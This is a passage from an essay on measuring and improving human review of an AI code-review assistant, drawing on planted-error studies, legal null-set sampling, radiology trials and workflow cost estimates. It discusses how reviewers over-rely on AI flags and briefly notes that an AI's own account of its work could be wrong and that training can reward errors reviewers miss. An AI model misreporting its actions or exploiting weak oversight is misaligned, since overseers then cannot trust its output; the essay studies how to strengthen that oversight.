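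A software company would find it hard to collect that many from one programmer. Someone who reviews 40 changes a week, 3% of them with a planted bug, would need about 83 weeks to see 100 planted bugs, and the company might replace its assistant several times in that period. But 50 such programmers would together review 385 changes with planted bugs in less than seven weeks, so the company could measure the team's performance long before it could rate any individual.

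The airport's X-ray machines had no automatic detection of explosives, so the study can't show whether officers relied on a computer. To measure reliance in code review, the company would plant bugs that its assistant is known to miss and switch the assistant off for a random half of them. It would also have to switch the assistant off for some ordinary changes, or programmers could guess where the bugs were. It would have to remove every planted bug before anyone used the code.

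American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports a similar proposal for banks from the consultant Leigh Coney. Companies would periodically insert errors into AI output, track whether reviewers caught them, and share the results anonymously with the team. Coney also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are before and after checking. High confidence with low accuracy would be a sign of complacency.

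### Sampling what nobody flagged

Lawyers have developed a method that needs no planted errors. In a lawsuit, one side may have to find every relevant document in a collection too large for anyone to read. Software or a keyword search selects documents for people to review. Grossman and Cormack (2020) call the rest the "null set" in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*. Reading a random sample of the null set gives an estimate of how many relevant documents the search missed.

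*There is no one size fits all sample size*, from ACEDS, an association of electronic discovery specialists, gives an example in which reviewers read 1,078 documents from the null set and find three relevant ones. The relevant share of the null set is then likely between 0.06% and 0.81%, or 60 to 810 missed documents, so the search would have found between 83% and 99% of all the relevant documents. The range is wide because the sample contained only three relevant documents.

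The best-known use of sampling, in Blair and Maron's *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985), produced a much worse result. The study tested a search system that held almost 40,000 documents for the defence in a large corporate lawsuit. Two lawyers had paralegals repeat and refine each search until the lawyers believed they had at least 75% of the relevant documents. Across 40 requests, they had found only 20% on average.

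The lawyers could easily have been misled about how much their searches missed, since 79% of the documents that came back were relevant. A programmer who judges an assistant by how often its flags are correct can make the same mistake. Blair and Maron didn't let the lawyers know when they were judging documents from a sample instead of the results of their own searches. This kept the lawyers from defending their earlier work, deliberately or not.

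For most requests, less than 2% of the collection was relevant, so a random sample small enough to review would have contained very few relevant documents. The researchers therefore sampled only the parts of the collection that they expected to contain many. They could not count relevant documents elsewhere, so the true share of relevant documents found may have been lower than 20%.

To measure missed errors, a company needs to recheck samples of both flagged and unflagged programs. If it samples only unflagged ones, it will overlook errors that sit beside those the assistant found. The charity's receipt function, for example, would never appear in such a sample, because the assistant had flagged its comma bug. ACEDS's *The elusion illusion and the AI revolution* warns of a similar problem in document review, where sampling only the documents a search left out can make the search look better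 than it was. It recommends also sampling documents that people have reviewed.

The second check also has to be much better than the first. Suppose the company samples 1,078 unflagged programs and 29 of them (2.7%, as in an earlier example) are faulty. A reviewer who catches 41% of the bugs the assistant misses will find 12 and put the error rate at 1.1%. Even reading a document for relevance is an imperfect check. Grossman and Cormack cite a study in which human reviewers identified 59% of the relevant documents on average. For code, the second check might include extra time, tests written from the specification and a specialist who hasn't seen the assistant's review.

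*From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that this kind of sampling does not carry over from document searches to text that AI generates. A search covers a fixed collection, but if an AI-written legal brief leaves out an important precedent, nothing in the brief shows that it is missing, so someone has to redo the research to find it. This is a good objection to judging one brief by the error rate of others. But a company with thousands of AI-written programs can still redo the review on a random few hundred to estimate the overall error rate, though that will be expensive.

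### Planted errors and real ones

Planted errors can be too easy to find. In 1972, the programmer Harlan Mills proposed planting bugs in software and using the share that testers found to estimate the number of real bugs. According to Briand and colleagues, later researchers objected that planted bugs were much easier to find than real ones. If testers find 15 of 20 planted bugs and 30 real ones, Mills's method gives an estimate of 40 real bugs in total. But if the testers found only half of the real bugs, there are 60.

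The bugs can also be too hard, as when OpenAI's contractors chose ones that an existing critic had missed. Either way, both the miss rates and the reliance effect change, because reliance can add misses only among bugs that reviewers would otherwise have caught.

People who plant bugs may also choose mistakes that a person would make. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) suggests that AI agents may make mistakes that differ from human ones and that reviewers may struggle to identify. A company that wants to test reviewers on AI-written code should therefore take at least some bugs from the model's own earlier programs. Researchers in the NASA experiments did something similar with human errors, putting back defects that people had made while writing the documents or had found later in development.

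The number of errors matters as well as their kind. Reviewers who find a bug in every second program will search harder than they do at work. Rare errors also make people more dependent on an aid, so a study with many bugs may understate reliance. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* spreads its 12 errors per paper over three copies to make each copy more realistic, but four errors in a copy may still be more than a reviewer expects.

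Testing at realistic rates takes many hours. If 2% of the programs contain a bug that the assistant missed, collecting 385 judgments of such bugs requires 19,250 program reviews per group, or about 3,200 hours at ten minutes each. Raising the share to 20% cuts the time to about 320 hours but changes what the study measures. Planting errors in everyday work, as airports do with fake threats, makes realistic rates practical because people are doing the reviews anyway. However, the planted errors still make faults more common, and airports use fake threats partly to keep officers alert.

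### Errors that never enter the record

A company could record real errors as people find them instead of planting fake ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track defects in AI-generated work, along with whether a person reviewed the work, how much AI assisted with the review and when someone discovered the defect. A bug found after an AI-assisted review would be a real shared miss if the assistant had not flagged it.

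A company's record of missed bugs contains only those that somebody eventually found. Suppose the assistant and the human reviewers all missed the same 170 bugs, and users later reported 50 of them. The other 120 may be the least noticeable, and the company doesn't know they exist. The number reported also depends on how many people use the program and for how long.

A new kind of checker can reveal errors missing from an existing record. In *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025), a study of defects that make software hard to use, ChatGPT and Gemini found 55 defects that no human inspector had reported, which lengthened the original list by 76%. Anyone who had treated the inspectors' list as complete would have overestimated the share of defects they caught. But the AI systems also missed most of the defects the inspectors had found, so the longer list was probably incomplete too.

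Planting errors avoids this problem for the planted errors, because they are on the list even if nobody finds them. *To Err Is Human* (2025) planted 90 mistakes in copies of AI papers to test an automated checker, and measured what share of them it found. The papers may have contained other mistakes, but nobody knew how many.

The list of planted errors still depends on what its makers think to include. They can easily forget to plant omissions, which people may be especially useful for catching. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI judges had particular trouble noticing what was missing from clinical notes. It cites a study by Biro and co-workers in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, but did about as well on omissions as on false statements. The two studies used different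 tasks, so the comparison is tentative. If it holds, a study without omissions would leave out many of the errors that an assistant misses and a person might catch.

Even a broad list may contain kinds of error in the wrong proportions. Litvak planted errors evenly across categories and doesn't know how common each is in real papers. He considers a correction based on detection rates. If reviewers catch only 10% of the planted errors of some kind, each real error of that kind they find would count as ten. This correction doesn't work for a kind that no reviewer ever catches, because there are no finds to multiply.

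## Ways of making the human check more independent

In the earlier example of 1,000 errors, the AI and the human reviewer both missed 170. Removing reliance on the AI completely would prevent 52 of those shared misses but leave the other 118, because people miss those errors even when they haven't seen the AI's flags.

### Judging before seeing the flags

The most direct change is to have the reviewer record her own judgment before she sees the assistant's flags. A missing flag can't make her skip a search she has already done, though she may search less carefully if she knows the flags are coming.

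In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three *cognitive forcing functions*, which are steps built into a task to make people think before they accept an answer. The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognized and suggested replacements. In a quarter of the meals, it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, so its advice concerned the wrong one. Some participants saw the advice at once, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it.

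Where the AI was wrong, people working without it picked the right ingredient 49% of the time. People who saw its advice at once did so 8% of the time, and people with a forcing function 27%. The reliance effect was therefore 41 percentage points with the ordinary display and 22 with the forcing functions. Accuracy across all meals was almost the same with both (56% and 57%), so the forcing functions must have lowered accuracy by a few points where the AI was right.

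The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a delay. Participants also found the forcing functions more complex to use, and those who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. If a team lets its reviewers choose the display they find most pleasant, they may therefore choose the one that misleads them most.

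In a task closer to finding errors, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared people who searched a mammogram before seeing the computer's marks with people who saw the marks immediately. Those who searched first missed fewer cancers overall, without raising more false alarms. When the marks were optional, people seldom asked for them.

Results with professionals are less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 kinds of finding. Eleven saw the AI's output with the X-rays, and eight saw it only after recording their own answers. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. When the AI flagged nothing, the figures were 7% and 8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

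The paper also reports something close to a conditional miss rate for findings on which radiologists usually agree. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start missed 27% of the findings it had missed, and those who made their own judgment before seeing it missed 25%. The study had so few radiologists that it could have failed to detect a reduction of 15 percentage points. But the true effect may have been small, because both groups worked through the same list of 33 findings, which may have kept them checking for findings the AI had not flagged.

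The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, or 5% of the cases where they and the AI disagreed, although the AI was more accurate than they were. Judging first can therefore keep people from relying too much on the assistant but make them trust their own first answer too much. Programmers may be easier to persuade, since they can often run the code to test what the AI flags.

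It is uncertain how much longer readers take when they see the AI's marks only after their own reading. Fogliato and colleagues' two groups both averaged just over three minutes per image. Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, pooled three studies of lung scans read in this order and estimated that it added 78 seconds per scan to unaided reading (95% confidence interval −58 to 213). An earlier review, *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, found that readers detected about two percentage points more when they saw the AI's marks second, but took longer than when they saw them from the start.

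The assistant shouldn't see the reviewer's first judgment either, because a language model that reads her conclusion before writing its own review may agree with it.

### The assistant as a separate reader

A reviewer who judges before seeing the assistant's answer must still decide what to do when they disagree. Another arrangement has the reviewer and the assistant judge separately and gives their disagreements to someone else. Swedish breast screening already used a similar arrangement with human readers. Two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and if either found it suspicious, two radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman.

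The ScreenTrustCAD trial added an AI as a third reader for 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. The radiologists saw the AI's result only if the case reached the discussion (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). Because all three readings were separate, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found.

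| First-stage readers | Cases sent to discussion | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

The AI missed 23 of the 269 known cancers. The first radiologist caught 15 of those 23 but missed the other eight, or about 35%, which only the second radiologist caught. The true share missed by both the AI and the first radiologist must be at least that high, because the trial did not verify cases that all three readers passed, so any cancers among them were not counted.

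Replacing one radiologist with the AI also saved time. Per 100,000 women, it removed 100,000 readings and added 1,562 discussions. Even if each discussion took two radiologists five times as long as a reading, the discussions would use up less than a sixth of the time saved. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated the same change on 275,900 past cases and estimated that it would cut human workload by 30–45%, despite more disagreements to settle.

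Those savings depend on the programme having used two human readers before. A software company that has one person review each program would save nothing by adding a separate AI reader, and it would have to pay someone to settle the disagreements.

The discussion can also discard what the AI contributes. In ScreenTrustCAD, only the AI flagged 1,898 cases. The radiologists recalled 87 of those women (4.6%), and 19 of the 87 had cancer (22%). *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports from a later analysis that the radiologists recalled 14.2% of the cases flagged by a single radiologist, and 3.4% of those recalled had cancer. The radiologists evidently wanted stronger evidence before recalling a woman whom only the AI had flagged, and may have dismissed some cancers as a result.

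Dembrower and colleagues suggest that knowing two colleagues had already seen nothing suspicious made reviewers more likely to dismiss the AI's flags when they discussed them. A company could hide the source of each flag, but reviewers might then correct fewer mistakes, since Sossavi and colleagues' mammogram readers corrected more when they knew who or what had made the first reading.

### Warnings about how the aid fails

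A warning is meant to change how much the reviewer trusts the assistant without changing the workflow. It takes a minute to read, so the review stays almost as fast. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* tested warnings on people with no medical training who searched mammograms for cancer with the help of red boxes. In the first experiment, half of the 40 participants read that the boxes greatly helped people find cancers, and the other half read that the boxes could cause people to miss one. Both groups missed about the same number of cancers.

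The second experiment used much stronger wording. One group of 20 people read that the boxes were often wrong and should be ignored, and another group of 20 read that they should use the boxes. The warned group missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place, and correct boxes still helped them. But the warning made no significant difference when there was no box, the case most like an assistant that flags nothing. In a third experiment, with cancers in only 10% of the images, the strong warning reduced false alarms but not misses.

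The evidence for fewer misses was weak by the researchers' own statistical standard. The comparison group had also been told to rely on the boxes, which may explain some of the difference.

European law nevertheless puts some weight on awareness. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). An ordinary code review assistant would usually fall outside the high-risk category.

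A specific warning might help more than a general one. In the earlier example, the assistant left 740 programs unflagged, and all 20 faulty ones were among the 100 that handled dates. A reviewer who is told that the assistant misses date bugs knows to read those 100, whereas a warning that it sometimes makes mistakes doesn't help her choose. But the company has to discover the pattern first, and the warning becomes misleading if a new version of the assistant misses other kinds of bugs instead.

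### Unaided checks and planted errors

A company that doesn't know where its assistant fails can fully review a random share of the unflagged programs with the assistant switched off. The reviewer shouldn't know that the assistant passed them, since she would then know they are probably sound. The sample should therefore also include some flagged programs, with their flags hidden.

Random unaided review of unflagged programs catches few errors for the time it takes. If a full review takes ten minutes, checking 10% of the 740 unflagged programs takes about 12 hours and finds less than one error on average. The review is more useful because it can reveal a pattern like the date bugs and keeps reviewers in practice. If the company also trains its model on these judgments, training penalizes some errors that assisted reviewers would have let through. This makes it one of the few remedies here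 that address training pressure as well as reliance, though a small sample will penalize such errors only occasionally.

Planted errors give reviewers a reason to search the unflagged programs themselves. Suppose the company takes 54 of the sound ones and plants bugs that the assistant misses. Then 10% of the unflagged programs are faulty instead of 2.7%, and a reviewer who reads them in full finds an error about once in 24 programs instead of once in 90. If she gets as much credit for a planted bug as for a real one, the reading becomes worth her time. But she would need 123 hours to read all 740 programs, and she would still find only about eight real errors.

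Making errors more common should also counter the low-prevalence effect. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* studied the effect in mammography but did not test whether planting cases in real work makes readers better at finding the real ones. The airport data also don't show that planting helps, since officers' scores on fake and real items could be linked simply because some officers are better at finding both.

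A code reviewer could also get immediate feedback, as airport officers do. If she learns that she keeps missing errors in boundary signs, she can start testing boundary dates, which would make those errors easier to find. Feedback can reduce shared difficulty this way, at least for the kinds of error the company thinks to plant.

### Listing what the assistant did not check

An assistant could end each review with a list of the files it did not open, the tests it did not run and the rules it did not have. The reviewer would then know where the lack of a flag is not evidence that the code is sound. Reading the list takes little time, although following it up may take a lot. The list should come from a log of the assistant's actions, since a model's own account could be wrong.

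This would not have caught the error in the charity's receipt function. The assistant read the date condition and found nothing wrong with it, so it would not have put the condition on the list. A reviewer might even have taken its absence as a sign that the condition was safe.

In the closest experimental evidence, from Buçinca and colleagues, people who saw a note of the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure did no better than people who saw its advice without the note. The AI's uncertainty may be more useful for deciding whether the AI or a human handles a case. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a method in which an AI makes the recall decision alone when it is confident, and two radiologists read the remaining cases. This saves the radiologists time but removes the human check on the AI's confident mistakes. In the fact-checking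 study by Jain and colleagues, such mistakes made up more than half of the AI's errors.

Other methods change what the reviewer receives. An assistant that shows evidence without a verdict gives her less to defer to. An assistant from a different model family than the overseen model may avoid some of that model's blind spots. A written specification gives both the assistant and the reviewer something to check the program against.

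### One hundred expert hours

To compare these workflows, suppose the company has 100 expert hours to review 1,000 programs, of which 100 are faulty. The assistant flags 80 of the faulty programs and 180 sound ones. Reading a program in full, checking a flagged one and settling a disagreement each take ten minutes. Reviewers accept every correct flag and raise no false alarms of their own. Programs they don't reach have to wait.

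| Use of the 100 hours | Programs finished | Errors caught | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read without the assistant | 600 | 36 | 24 |
| Check the flags, then skim the rest | 1,000 | 83 | 17 |
| Check the flags, then read 340 of the rest in full | 1,000 | 84 | 16 |
| Check the flags, then read the 100 date programs in full (60 hours) | 1,000 | 88 | 12 |
| Judge each program first, then see its flags | 600 | 53 | 7 |
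| Separate readings, with a third person settling disagreements | 490 | 43 | 6 |

Judging first leaves errors in 1.2% of the finished programs, compared with 1.7% for skimming, but it also leaves 400 programs unreviewed when the hours run out. The calculation also favours judging first, because it assumes that the reviewer spends no extra time on the flags and accepts every correct one. If she changed her mind as rarely as the veterinary radiologists did, she would catch only a few more errors than the 36 she finds alone. With separate readings, someone else makes the decision, which avoids that problem but means that even fewer programs are finished.

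A reviewer who carefully reads 340 randomly chosen unflagged programs catches only about one more error than if she skims all 740. Errors are rare in those programs, and she misses most of them even when she reads carefully. Knowing that the assistant fails on dates helps her much more, because she then knows where to focus.

It therefore makes sense to slow down some reviews more than others. For programs that handle bank details, where one missed error could do more harm than weeks of delay, a company might have reviewers form their own judgment before seeing the AI's flags. For other programs, it might let them start from the flags.

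Even when the reviewer reads all 100 date programs with full attention, she misses 12 faulty ones. Reliance on the assistant doesn't cause these errors, so hiding its flags or warning her about it won't help. But that plan leaves 40 hours unused, enough to spend 24 minutes per date program writing tests from the specification and running them. If the tests exposed half of the 12 errors, six would remain. For the charity's function, the test that matters uses a single gift dated 31 December.
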